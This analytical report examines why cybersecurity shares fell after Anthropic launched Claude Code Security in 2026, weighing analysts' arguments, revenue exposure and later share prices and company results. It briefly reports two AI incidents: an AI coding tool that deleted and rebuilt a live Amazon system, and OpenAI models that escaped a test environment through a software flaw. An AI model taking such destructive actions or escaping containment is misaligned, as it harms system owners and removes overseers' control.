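Barclays said the fall in cybersecurity shares "seems incongruent" (Suresh, 2026, *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*). The bank thought Claude Code Security looked like a tool for developers, and saw no competition between it and any company the bank covers, including CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, SailPoint and Palo Alto Networks.

On Monday, Shrenik Kothari of the investment bank Baird called the fall "a panic-driven, narrative-led selloff". According to Singh, Kothari's reasons were that Claude Code Security does not detect live intrusions, stop attacks in progress or manage compiled software in production.

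According to Benzinga's summary of a note published on Tuesday, Madeline Brooks of Bank of America argued that AI code scanning lacks three things that runtime products have: a view of live systems, the power to act on them, and the vendor's own data. If an attacker takes over the invoice website's server, a code scanner cannot detect the attack, disconnect the server, or compare the attack with earlier ones on other customers.

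Brooks added that runtime products need near-perfect accuracy, while AI tools are sensitive to the wording of a prompt and "lose context outside well-bounded tasks". This point is less durable than the others because AI models may well become more accurate, whereas a tool that only reads code will never be able to disconnect a server.

Brian Essex of JPMorgan said the reaction "appears overdone" for vendors with broad platforms, because code scanners compete with static analysis companies, not with CrowdStrike's runtime products. He also argued that established vendors have customer relationships and threat data that are hard to copy, and that they can use the same AI models as any newcomer, according to Circlo.

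Yet Essex cut the price target for CrowdStrike from $582 to $472, according to *CrowdStrike Selloff 'Overdone' After Anthropic's Security Tool Debut, Says JPMorgan* (Kumaresan, 2026). The 19% cut was slightly larger than the 17% fall in the shares over two days. Essex attributed it to lower valuations, not weaker business, and the new target was still 35% above Monday's closing price. Still, Essex accepted much of the fall in CrowdStrike's share price while disagreeing with investors about the company's prospects.

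#### The analysts' interests

Banks earn fees when companies issue shares or buy competitors, so a bank may hope for business from the companies its analysts rate. Okta's shares were among those that fell, and Brooks, Kothari and Joseph Gallo of Jefferies all appear as analysts in the transcript of its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2024). Analysts can still be critical of companies they follow, as Gallo was when he predicted that the pressure on cybersecurity shares would grow.

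The analysts' earlier recommendations may have influenced their response to the panic. According to Zakomoldina, Okta and Cloudflare had 83 recommendations between them, and only four were to sell. Most analysts would have had to reverse a published opinion to agree with the sellers. Their near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence that the panic was premature, and their technical arguments deserve more weight than the number of analysts who agreed.

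### Would safer code reduce the need for runtime security?

Anthropic could hurt CrowdStrike without competing with it. If AI removed most software flaws before release, attackers would have fewer ways in, and companies might spend less on detecting attacks.

Rapid7's *Claude Code Security and the AI Market Reaction* (2026) argues that the panic was premature because modern attacks also exploit wrong settings, excessive permissions and stolen logins, none of which a developer can fix in the code. Rapid7 sells detection and response services, so it has an interest in the argument, but CrowdStrike's data also show that most of the attacks it detects involve no malware.

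Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush expected AI to increase demand for cybersecurity, because attackers can use it to launch cheaper and larger attacks. SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026) cites CrowdStrike figures that support this view. AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in a year, and intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. However, CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, and part of the 89% increase may reflect better detection of AI use.

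AI programs can also do damage without an attacker. According to Forrester, the Financial Times reported on launch day that Kiro, an AI coding tool used inside Amazon, had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system. Amazon blamed a user error that had given the tool too many permissions. Either way, the outage supports the view that companies with more AI agents will need stricter control over what each one can access, which identity companies such as Okta sell.

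This makes it unlikely that better code scanning alone would shrink the market for runtime security, though it doesn't guarantee that the extra money will go to today's vendors.

### Exposure by segment

CSIS went through the industry segment by segment. The table compares its assessment with the two-day falls of the listed companies it names.

| Segment | Exposure to Claude Code Security, according to CSIS | Companies named | Two-day fall |
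|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, SCA and related tools | Direct, and possibly severe | Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk, Black Duck | No listed shares |
| Endpoint and network | No additional exposure | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Fortinet | 4.5% to 17% |
| Identity | Limited | Okta, SailPoint | 15% to 16% |
| Cloud | Limited | Wiz, Orca Security | No listed shares |

CSIS also expected dynamic testing to become more important, because a code scanner can't easily tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the live system. CSIS thought vendors of such testing, including Invicti, StackHawk and Rapid7, would probably grow.

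CSIS does not sell security products or recommend shares, so it is more independent than the banks and vendors. But its assessment, by the research intern Peter Dohr, is based on what each kind of product does and contains no new data on sales or customers. Dohr also repeats Kothari's phrase about a panic-driven selloff when he concludes that markets overreacted, so his opinion is not fully separate from Kothari's.

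The assessment is most convincing where it compares products, because a code scanner does a different job from a login service, however much the scanner improves. But "no additional exposure" is too strong for the endpoint companies. CSIS expected log analysis and incident response to continue uninterrupted, while Forrester expected AI companies to automate the sorting of alerts next. According to SecureWorld, UBS thought AI might reduce spending on code scanning and on some of the software that analyses security records, but not on endpoint, identity, network or cloud platforms. CSIS also acknowledged that later AI products might affect companies that Claude Code Security did not.

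#### How much revenue could code scanning replace?

A rough calculation can test the objection. CrowdStrike had $5.25 billion of ARR at the end of January, according to CrowdStrike. Of its 33 modules, one helps developers deal with vulnerabilities before deployment. Suppose that every module earns the same amount and that Anthropic takes all the sales of that one:

$5.25 billion / 33 ≈ $159 million, or 3% of ARR

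This is probably too high, because CrowdStrike earns most from its established endpoint products. Just before the launch, investors valued the company at about 20 times its sales. At that multiple, losing $159 million in annual sales would reduce its market value by about $3.2 billion. The two-day loss was about $18 billion, more than five times as much. Friday's 8% fall alone was well over twice the calculated loss.

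Okta, which calls itself an "independent identity partner" (Okta, 2026), had revenue of $2.919 billion in the year to January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Code scanning could replace almost none of that revenue. But if investors kept valuing each dollar of sales as before, a 15% fall in the share price would correspond to a loss of about $438 million in yearly sales.

The next table applies the same reasoning to JFrog.

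| Company | Yearly sales | Sales that code scanning might replace | Lost sales that would match the two-day fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $5.25 billion | about $159 million (3%) | about $890 million (17%) |
| Okta | $2.92 billion | close to zero | about $438 million (15%) |
| JFrog | $532 million | $37 million (7%), plus an unknown amount | about $154 million (29%) |

Anthropic would have had to replace five or six average CrowdStrike modules, not one, for lost sales to justify the fall. This strongly supports Barclays and Kothari on whether the product could take the companies' current business.

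The calculation leaves out future growth, so it cannot show whether the shares were worth less. A cut of less than one percentage point in long-term growth can also produce a 17% fall. Investors who sold for that reason could agree with every technical point in Brooks's note, because they were betting on products that Anthropic had not yet launched, while most of the analysts' arguments were about Claude Code Security.

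### The chief executives' replies

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's co-founder and chief executive, responded on LinkedIn over the weekend that he had asked Claude to build a tool to replace CrowdStrike. Claude answered that this "isn't something I can do here" and that suggesting otherwise would be irresponsible, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Did AI just kill cyber?* (2026). Business Chief's *Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Claude also described CrowdStrike's technology as "not something you can replicate with a script".

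The exchange was good publicity but poor evidence, because Claude's answer contains no information about Anthropic's plans. Investors feared that Anthropic would use its money and engineers to build competing products over several years. Few thought that a customer would replace CrowdStrike with a program written in one chat.

Kurtz made a better argument in another post, that companies need an "independent, battle-tested platform". A company that uses Claude to write its code, check the code and monitor the live system depends on one supplier at every stage. If the model makes a mistake while writing the code, it may make the same mistake while checking it. Independence is valuable to such a customer, though Kurtz had a commercial interest in stressing it.

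Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, questioned the market's fears about AI in general on the company's results call on 17 February, three days before the launch. An analyst had asked whether those fears resembled the ones of 2018 and 2019, when customers were moving from their own servers to the cloud, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Arora said he was "confused" about why the market saw AI as a threat to cybersecurity, since customers were asking for more AI in their security products.

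Arora's main argument was that language models are no threat to security products until they reach 99.9% accuracy, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO*. Current models seem far from that, judging by the false warnings that Li and colleagues recorded, although finding flaws in code is a different task from detecting attacks.

But 99.9% means little without a definition. If a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day and one is a real attack, a program that dismisses every alert is right 99.99% of the time and still misses the attack. A useful test would count missed attacks and false alarms separately and compare the model with the products and analysts it might replace, but Arora gave no such figures.

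Arora also argued that a general language model cannot replace the data on threats to its customers that Palo Alto Networks uses to train its models. Brooks and Morningstar saw the same advantage, which lasts only as long as AI developers cannot get similar data. Arora was speaking to shareholders worried about the company's results.

### The dispute over JFrog

JFrog is the hardest case for those who called the selling irrational, because its products check software before release. Forrester and the analysts who defended the company disagreed over how much it matters that JFrog handles binaries (finished packages) rather than source code.

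A record of every package matters most when the danger comes from somebody else's code. Suppose Claude has found and fixed every flaw in the invoice website's code, and a month later researchers discover a serious vulnerability in a third-party component that the website uses. The company now has to find out which of its running programs contain that component. The record would show this, while another reading of the company's own code might not. Yoav Landman, JFrog's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave the real example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. Many companies struggled because they did not know which of their releases contained it.

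Some malicious packages attack as soon as a developer installs them, so a tool that scans the code afterwards would be too late. JFrog's Curation product checks packages before anyone at the customer's company can download them.

The investment bank BTIG compared software to a cake, in which Claude improves the recipe and JFrog makes sure the ingredients are not poisonous. But Claude can also help make the ingredients safer, since Anthropic's researchers found their 500 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, which other companies build into their software. Somebody still has to keep bad packages out and record where each one is used.

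#### JFrog's exposed revenue

The 7% of revenue that JFrog attributes to its core security products understates its exposure. The figure covers Advanced Security and Curation but leaves out Xray, its main scanner, according to the transcript of its February results call on the data site Stock Alarm. JFrog includes Xray in its more expensive subscriptions, and MarketBeat's *JFrog Says AI Coding Agents Won’t Replace Binary Security* reports that about 3,000 customers use it. If a cheaper AI scanner made Xray unnecessary, some of those customers might switch to a cheaper subscription, and the lost revenue would not show up in the security figure.

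Security is also growing faster than the rest of JFrog's business. According to JFrog (2026), its core security products made up 10% of ARR and 16% of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted sales not yet recorded as revenue. Those obligations totaled $566 million, so security accounted for about $91 million. Investors who paid a high price for JFrog's growth were paying partly for these products.

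Even 16% is just over half of the 29% the shares lost over two days. Lost sales would justify the whole fall only if Anthropic took all of the core security business and a large part of what customers pay for storage and Xray.

Raymond James, another investment bank, also called the fall "excessive" and kept its positive rating. MEXC's *JFrog (FROG) Stock Drops 20% After Anthropic’s Claude Code Security Launch* (2026) also gives the opposing case. Customers who find Anthropic's scanner good enough may put off buying JFrog's extra security modules, and Anthropic could start scanning finished packages itself.

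In its replies, JFrog conceded part of this. Landman expected AI companies to make detecting flaws in source code so widely available that it might "feel commoditized". In JFrog's *The Tide of AI* (2026), chief executive Shlomi Ben Haim asked what would happen if AI companies built JFrog's products too. He did not claim that they couldn't, but argued that large companies will use AI agents from several developers and will want one neutral system to record and control what all those agents produce.

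That is a good argument for JFrog's storage and control business, since a company that uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may not want either of them to keep the only record. The argument is weaker for JFrog's scanners, because a customer can easily run scanners from several suppliers on the same package. Forrester was probably right that JFrog had more to lose than CrowdStrike or Okta, but it treated the whole company as mainly a scanner business.

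JFrog's board backed its case by authorising the company to buy back $300 million of its own shares, about 7% of its market value after launch day. JFrog's executives and directors, however, had sold about $25 million of shares in the 90 days before the launch, according to MEXC. Executives often schedule such sales far in advance, so the sales are weak evidence of what they expected from AI.

Glenn Weinstein, chief executive of Cloudsmith, also defended the need for package controls. He told SecurityWeek that most code in live systems comes from third-party binaries rather than from a company's own developers or AI agents. Cloudsmith competes with JFrog, so Weinstein had an interest in defending the market they share, though not JFrog itself.

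### Specialists who thought the shock partly right

Several specialists thought investors had noticed a real change but overestimated how many companies it would affect. Rapid7 wrote that "displacement is real" in problems with clear limits. Many flaws in code belong to known types with predictable causes, which suits AI well. Live networks change constantly and contain products from many vendors, so Rapid7 did not expect the same displacement there.

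David Brumley of Bugcrowd, which organises outside researchers to look for flaws, told SecureWorld that AI reduces the value of certain features but increases the total amount of security work. He compared the situation with radiology. Around 2016, some people advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI had beaten humans on certain tests, yet training programmes for diagnostic radiology are now at record size. The example shows that a profession can survive the automation of some of its tasks, but it is less reassuring for shareholders, because strong demand for specialists does not protect the companies that sell them tools.

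John Bambenek, a security consultant, doubted that AI could keep up with attackers, because it learns from the past while researchers have to find new threats. His argument is only partly convincing, since Claude, though trained on old examples, had already found hundreds of flaws that nobody had reported. But most of these flaws were of familiar types, and recognising a new method of attack may be harder.

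Guy Flechter, chief executive of Sola Security, thought the change would reach beyond application security. Flechter did not expect Claude to replace endpoint, identity or cloud platforms. He expected AI to take over the manual work of connecting them, such as identity audits and investigations that draw on several products. Sola sells an AI platform for this kind of work and would benefit if he were right. His prediction agrees with Forrester's about alerts.

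Joe Silva, chief executive of the vulnerability management company Spektion, saw a fundamental shift in application security. Silva argued that attackers and defenders can use the same models, but that attackers put new abilities to use faster. In that case, finding flaws faster will help customers only if they also fix them faster.

Forrester called the shock both accurate and overreaching. It expected the shares of identity, endpoint and network companies to recover, but warned that such corrections can take quarters rather than days. Investors who thought the fall was a mistake could therefore still lose money by buying too early.

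Trend Micro's *CISOs in a Pinch* compared the tool to a better smoke detector, which does not remove the need for a fire department. Trend Micro sells runtime security, and its own shares had fallen. CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, used the same comparison but cautioned, as most of the analysts did not, that its verdict held only at the time of writing. AI was developing so fast, it said, that a product that truly threatened security companies could appear within weeks or even days.

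## Share prices from March to December 2026

CrowdStrike's shares recovered their losses in two weeks. They closed at $426.16 on 5 March, above the roughly $422 of 19 February, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026). The sector as a whole took longer to recover, falling again in late March and in April, both times after news of a stronger Anthropic model. A rally that began in May then lifted several of the companies far above their pre-launch prices.

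### The falls of March and April

On 27 March investors learned that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, the model it later supplied to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Global X's BUG fund fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023, according to AllMind AI's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model*. It was then down more than 21% for the year, compared with about 11% just before the February launch. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5% that day, and Cloudflare lost about 3.4%. Okta lost 7.7%, based on closing prices from Stock Alarm (2026). Tenable, one of the biggest losers on 23 February, was down more than 13% in early trading, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026).

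Mythos probably contributed less to this fall than Claude Code Security did to the one on launch day. The wider market rose on 20 February, but on 27 March it dropped sharply because of geopolitical worries, according to Observer-Reporter's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know*.

The companies' share prices had also begun to diverge. CrowdStrike and Okta closed about 5% higher on 27 March than on 23 February, even though BUG was at a new low. Zscaler had fallen more than 40% since the start of the year, about twice as much as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, according to AllMind AI's *Cybersecurity Stocks Can't Seem to Catch a Break*.

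Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April set off another round of selling. Privette calls it "Bloody Cyber Week" and puts the loss in market value at close to $30 billion. CrowdStrike fell 11% over 9 and 10 April, losing about $12 billion in market value. Okta fell 17% over the same two days, more than the 15% it had lost in February.

In February CrowdStrike had fallen further than Okta. One possible reason for the change is that CrowdStrike was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and Okta was not. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic would work with CrowdStrike before competing with it, but two companies are too few to test this explanation.

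Okta closed at $62.93 on 10 April, so investors who had bought its shares on 23 February because the panic looked overdone had lost almost 10%. Okta rose 4% the following Monday. CrowdStrike rose 6.1% that day, helped by an upgrade from Wolfe Research, according to Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector*.

Mythos had shown that AI could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and by late April some commentators were treating the same news as a reason to buy. *5 Cybersecurity Stocks Most Likely to Benefit* (South, 2026) picked shares that would gain if AI threats led companies to spend more on security. Morningstar had made a similar argument in February, with little visible effect on prices.

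### The rally from May to August

*Cybersecurity Goes Vertical* (Smith, 2026) reports that First Trust's fund, CIBR, rose from $71 at the start of the year to $87 on 5 June, a gain of 22%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 8%. It also reports that CIBR gained 24% in the last thirty days of that period. This implies a price of about $70 in early May, slightly less than at the start of the year, so the fund made its entire gain for the period in about a month.

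Fortinet was up 82% for the year by then and Palo Alto Networks 48%. Cisco and Broadcom, which earn most of their money outside cybersecurity, made up about 15% of CIBR at the end of March, so the fund is not a pure measure of the sector.

Single companies made some very large moves:

- CrowdStrike rose 33% between 30 April and 15 May.
- JFrog rose 23.7% on 7 May, the day it reported quarterly results, according to Asuncion (2026), in *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day*.
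- Okta rose 30% on 29 May, from $94.72 to $123.27, according to Stoculator's *Okta, Inc. (OKTA) NASDAQ* (2026).

Okta first closed above its pre-launch price on 8 May, eleven weeks after the launch. JFrog did so sooner, even though its products seemed more exposed to Anthropic's tool. Equibles' *JFrog Ltd* (2026) gives a close of $50.61 on 2 April, 32 cents above the close on 19 February.

JFrog's main setback of the summer also involved AI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's program for fetching and storing software packages. OpenAI did not name the vendor. An analyst at Raymond James wrote that it could be JFrog, which sells software of this kind, and the shares fell 8% to $79.68 the next day. Nobody has confirmed the connection. Sanjit Singh of Morgan Stanley, who had called February's fall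 excessive, had downgraded JFrog a day earlier because the shares had become expensive, though he raised his price target from $80 to $95.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks reached record highs on 10 August, after a week of debate about AI agents at the Black Hat security conference. Tenable rose more than 7% that day, and Netskope and Zscaler about 5%, according to The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning*. CrowdStrike rose $11.32 from its previous close, which CrowdStrike (2026) lists as $214.42. Both figures are from after the company's share split.

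### September and October

On 14 September, shares in chip makers fell after leaders of AI companies called for slower AI development, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose. Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Rallied While AI Stocks Sank* suggests that investors had started to value security companies separately from the companies that build AI. But the rise would also make sense if investors still feared, as they had in February, that AI might replace security vendors, because slower development would give the vendors more time. A breach at the financial company Revolut was also in the news, which makes the day's share movements harder to interpret.

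Security shares reached new records early in October, then fell as investors began to question how AI companies would pay for their spending. By early afternoon on 16 October, SentinelOne was down 9%, Palo Alto Networks 7% and Zscaler 6%. CIBR was down 4%, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was down less than 2%. *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* (Moadel, 2026) notes that the security companies had based much of their recent sales pitch on AI.

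Investors had probably come to see AI as a source of demand for security, because these companies' shares fell when money for AI was short. If AI were mainly a threat to the companies, the shortage should have helped their shares. It is also possible that the shares fell further simply because they had risen so much.

CrowdStrike closed at $275.04 on 9 October, according to MarketBeat's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Stock Price, News & Analysis* (2026). By 6 November, 20 trading days later, it had fallen 21% to $216.90, while the S&P 500 fund lost 5.6%. CrowdStrike was still up 85% for the year, according to Equibles' *CRWD · CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* (2026).

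CrowdStrike's shares dropped again on 23 November, when the company announced that it would buy Zscaler with newly issued shares. *A $43.9 billion all-stock deal fuses two rival cyber firms* (Rojas, 2026) reported that they were down 8% at $210.77 before the market opened. By 4 December they had risen nearly 30% from that price. CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026) reported that they were trading near $272, up 133% for the year.

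### Privette's 13 companies

Privette's newsletter, Return on Security, follows 13 of the largest listed cybersecurity companies. In November it compared their share prices with the S&P 500 and with announcements from AI companies.

| Date in 2026 | 13 security shares, change since 2 January | S&P 500, change since 2 January |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | −19.8% | −4.8% |
| April low | −25.6% | – |
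| End of September | +74.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 November | +64.4% | +10.0% |

From the April low to 2 November, the group's value rose by about 121% (1.644 divided by 0.744).

The basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, not the same amount of money, so companies with higher share prices affect its value far more. For example, if a basket holds one share that costs $400 and one that costs $20, and the first doubles while the second halves, the basket rises from $420 to $810, a gain of 93%. An investor who had put equal amounts of money into both would have gained 25%. CrowdStrike's shares cost about $450 in early January, so they counted about five times as much as a share that cost $90.

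CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks together contributed 47.4 of the 64.4 percentage points, and the other 11 companies contributed 17. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects two very successful companies. If Privette chose the 13 by their market value in November, the result also favours companies whose shares had already done well. The result depends on the end date too, because CrowdStrike's shares fell more than 13% in the first week of November.

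Privette marked AI announcements on price charts and shaded some of the declines and rebounds to connect prices with the news. Privette acknowledges that the markers show only timing. The charts do not estimate what the shares would have done without each announcement, and shading selected declines makes it easy to overlook announcements that had no effect. The charts are useful as a chronology but are weaker evidence of cause than an event study.

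Privette concludes that investors misread AI in the spring and later corrected themselves. In this view, AI companies found so many vulnerabilities, and helped customers write so much new software, that there was more to protect than before, and security shares rightly stopped following AI headlines. October's fall counts against the claim that they stopped, because doubts about AI spending moved security shares more than they moved large technology shares in general.

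### Prices compared with February

CrowdStrike announced a four-for-one split in June, and trading at the new price was due to begin on 2 July, according to *CrowdStrike shares sink even as revenue EPS top estimates*. An investor who held one share on 19 February, worth about $422, had four in December, worth about $272 each:

4 × $272 = $1,088

$1,088 / $422 ≈ 2.58

The investment had gained 158%, from $105.50 (February's price of $422 divided by four) to $272. Comparing $272 directly with $422 would wrongly suggest a loss of 36%.

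Equibles lists CrowdStrike's lowest close of the previous 52 weeks as $87.56. That is a quarter of its 24 February close of $350.25, so the shares never closed lower during the sell-offs of March and April.

The next table compares later prices with the closes just before the launch and at the end of the two-day fall. CrowdStrike's February prices are adjusted for its share split. The other four companies show no sign of having split their shares.

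| Company | Close on 19 Feb | Close on 23 Feb | Later price | Change since 19 Feb | Change since 23 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | about $105.50 | $87.58 | about $272 (4 Dec) | +158% | +211% |
| Okta | about $81.80 | $69.51 | $189.04 (1 Dec, after hours) | +131% | +172% |
| Palo Alto Networks | $150.99 | $144.14 | $343.31 (16 Oct, afternoon) | +127% | +138% |
| JFrog | $50.29 | about $35.70 | $95.15 (30 Oct) | +89% | +167% |
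| Zscaler | about $169 | about $143 | about $195 (20 Nov) | +15% | +36% |

JFrog's price comes from EODHD's *Jfrog Ltd (FROG NASDAQ) stock market data APIs* (2026). Okta closed at $206.28 on 1 December, then fell about 8% after publishing its results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Okta Stock Beat, Topped $5 Billion in Backlog, and Still Dropped 8%* (2026). The next morning it was the worst performer in the S&P 500, according to the German article *Okta-Aktie -9%* (2026).

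Four of the five companies did far better than the S&P 500, which had gained 8% to 10% for the year by early November. That gain is a fair comparison because on 19 February the index was close to where it started the year.

Zscaler was the weakest of the five. CrowdStrike's offer valued each Zscaler share at $260.41, a 34% premium, according to Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026), so the price before the deal was about $195. At that price, Zscaler had beaten the general market by only a few percentage points after nine months and was still well below its earlier highs. The offer lifted the shares to about $231 before trading opened on 23 November. Since then their price has depended largely on CrowdStrike's, because Zscaler's shareholders will receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs if the deal goes through.

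In mid-October, Okta's shares were up 163% for the year but still 22% below their record high of February 2021, according to Total Real Returns (2026).

All five companies in the table recovered from the February fall, but they are not a random sample. The table omits Cloudflare, SailPoint, GitLab and the unlisted code-scanning specialists, so the recovery is weak evidence about the businesses with the most to lose.

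### Judging a price by hindsight

The later rise in the shares does not show that the sellers of February were wrong. A share price reflects several possible futures, only one of which happens. In the earlier example with two outcomes, a 34% chance of disruption made $83 a fair price. If the danger passes, the share returns to $100 and the buyer gains 20%, but $83 was still the right price given what anyone knew at the time.

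The gains were far too large for relief alone to explain. CrowdStrike rose by about $184 a share, adjusted for the split, between 23 February and 4 December. Only $18 of that made up for the two-day fall, and the other $166 took the shares above their price before investors had heard of Claude Code Security. If December's price shows that the shares were too cheap at $87.58, after the fall, it shows that they were also too cheap at $105.50, before it, so it isn't evidence that the panic in particular was a mistake.

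Investors who sold in February could not have known how well Mythos would find vulnerabilities, or what CrowdStrike and Okta would report in later quarters. This only partly excuses their decision, because the argument that AI would increase demand for security was already available. They gave it little weight, and later news made it much more convincing.

December's share prices also reflect investors' forecasts, and ten months is too short a time to show whether AI companies will take over the sorting of alerts in the 2030s. Investors may now be too optimistic. In June, Palo Alto Networks shares already traded at about 196 times the previous year's earnings, according to Smith, so even a small disappointment could make the price fall sharply.

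CrowdStrike's quick recovery is better evidence of an overreaction than its share price in December, because much less had changed by early March. By the close on 3 March, before CrowdStrike published its quarterly results that evening, its shares had regained $41 of the $72 they had lost. Investors had not yet heard of Mythos, and Claude Code Security was still the same limited preview. The shares regained the rest over the next two days, after the results were out. Okta's shares had regained only $3 of the $12 they had lost by 3 March, so this evidence is much stronger for CrowdStrike than for the sector.

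## Company results and buyer surveys since the fall

CrowdStrike, which lost the most market value in February, and JFrog, which lost the largest percentage, have both grown faster since the fall than before it. But neither is mainly a code-scanning company. The code-scanning specialists are private and do not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders know much less about the businesses that compete directly with Claude Code Security.

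### CrowdStrike

In the quarter to 31 October 2026, CrowdStrike's revenue rose 28% to $1.58 billion. Its net new ARR, the amount by which ARR grew during the quarter, was $419.2 million, 58% more than a year earlier and a record for the company. The table compares one quarter before the launch with the three quarters after it.

| Quarter to | Revenue | Change in a year | Net new ARR | Change in a year | ARR at the end | Change in a year |
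|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $1.23 billion | +22% | $265 million | +73% | $4.92 billion | +23% |
| 30 April 2026 | $1.39 billion | +26% | $256 million | +32% | $5.51 billion | +24% |
| 31 July 2026 | $1.47 billion | +26% | $333 million | +51% | $5.84 billion | +25% |
| 31 October 2026 | $1.58 billion | +28% | $419 million | +58% | $6.26 billion | +27% |

The 2025 figures come from CrowdStrike (2025) and Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike reports strong Q3, 22% revenue growth*. The latest figures come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing.

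The improvement began before the launch of Claude Code Security and continued after it. *Crwd rallies on $43.9 billion Zscaler deal, Q3 beats* (Walsh, 2026) reports that ARR growth sped up for the fifth quarter in a row in October 2026, so the first of the five was the quarter to October 2025.

The 73% rise in net new ARR in 2025 looks like the best result in the table partly because CrowdStrike had added only about $153 million in the same quarter of 2024. A faulty CrowdStrike update had crashed customers' Windows computers that July, and many customers were probably reluctant to buy. In dollars, the company added far more in the latest quarter than in any other in the table. Some of the growth since 2025 may still be a recovery from that incident, unrelated to AI.

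CrowdStrike also kept raising its forecasts. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) predicted that net new ARR for the year to January 2027 would be 27.7% higher than the year before, up from an earlier forecast of 22.5%. It raised the forecast to 34% in August and about 45% in November. By the end of October it had added $1.008 billion of net new ARR in nine months, about as much as in the whole previous year. The November forecast implies roughly $455 million for the final quarter, nearly 40% more than a year earlier.

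If customers were replacing CrowdStrike's products with AI tools, its gross retention rate should fall. This rate measures how much of existing customers' spending a company keeps, excluding extra purchases. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that both this rate and the net rate, which includes extra purchases, had risen. It also reported record net new annual recurring revenue from new customers, who had no CrowdStrike contract and could have chosen an AI alternative.

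There is also no sign of the pressure on prices that some investors feared. CrowdStrike's gross margin on subscriptions, the share of subscription revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 78% in the quarter to July, up from 77% a year earlier. Its operating loss shrank from $105 million to $33 million. CrowdStrike could still be cutting some prices, but the cuts would have to be small or offset by large savings elsewhere.

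Kurtz attributes much of the growth to AI. He said in August that the "Mythos moment" had convinced the mass market that companies adopting AI need security. Kurtz is a chief executive with products to sell, and other causes are plausible. ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026) mentions a string of prominent hacks, which would raise demand for endpoint security whether or not the attackers used AI.

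Most of the rise in CrowdStrike's market value came from investors paying more for each dollar of subscriptions. Market value more than doubled between the eve of the launch and late November, to about $235 billion, while ARR grew 19% between the end of January and the end of October.

### New products and old ones

Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's newest AI-related product, secures AI agents. It passed $100 million in ARR shortly after the October quarter ended, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). That is impressive for a first year, but it is only 1.6% of the company's ARR. Total ARR grew by $1.34 billion in the year to October. Even if Guardian had reached $100 million by then, other products would have contributed more than 90% of that growth.

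AI could still have contributed 10% or more of the growth, because the figures don't show why customers bought each product. A company that gives AI agents access to its laptops may buy more ordinary endpoint protection because of them, and CrowdStrike would count that sale under an old product.

24/7 Wall St. attributes the record quarter to Falcon Flex, a licensing model that encourages customers to buy more of their security from CrowdStrike. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) from customers who had adopted Flex doubled in a year to $2.29 billion in July. Much of the increase was probably not new business, because when an existing customer switches to Flex, all of its ARR is added to the total. The share of customers with six or more modules stayed at 51% between April and July, and the share with eight or more rose only from 25% to 26%. Sales of additional modules to existing customers therefore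 can't easily explain all of July's record, and new customers and larger deployments probably contributed a good deal.

CrowdStrike is also automating alert handling, which Forrester expected AI companies to take over. In the April quarter it introduced a service in which AI agents do some of its human analysts' routine work, and a platform on which customers can create their own security agents. It built the platform with Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also joined a CrowdStrike-led coalition to fix flaws that advanced AI models expose. For now the AI developers are CrowdStrike's suppliers and partners in this market, which fits the prediction by Gallo of Jefferies, though they could become competitors later.

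### The purchase of Zscaler

On 23 November, the day it reported results, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. It had $5.37 billion in cash, too little to cover the price. CrowdStrike's existing shareholders will own 84.1% of the combined company and Zscaler's will own 15.9%.

The number of shares is fixed, so the value of the offer changes with CrowdStrike's share price. At the early December price of $272, the same shares were worth about $52 billion.

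CrowdStrike's acquisition of Zscaler still needs regulatory approval and a shareholder vote. According to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, the companies expect to complete it between August 2027 and January 2028 and to start with more than $10 billion of combined annual recurring revenue. They already share 2,000 customers.

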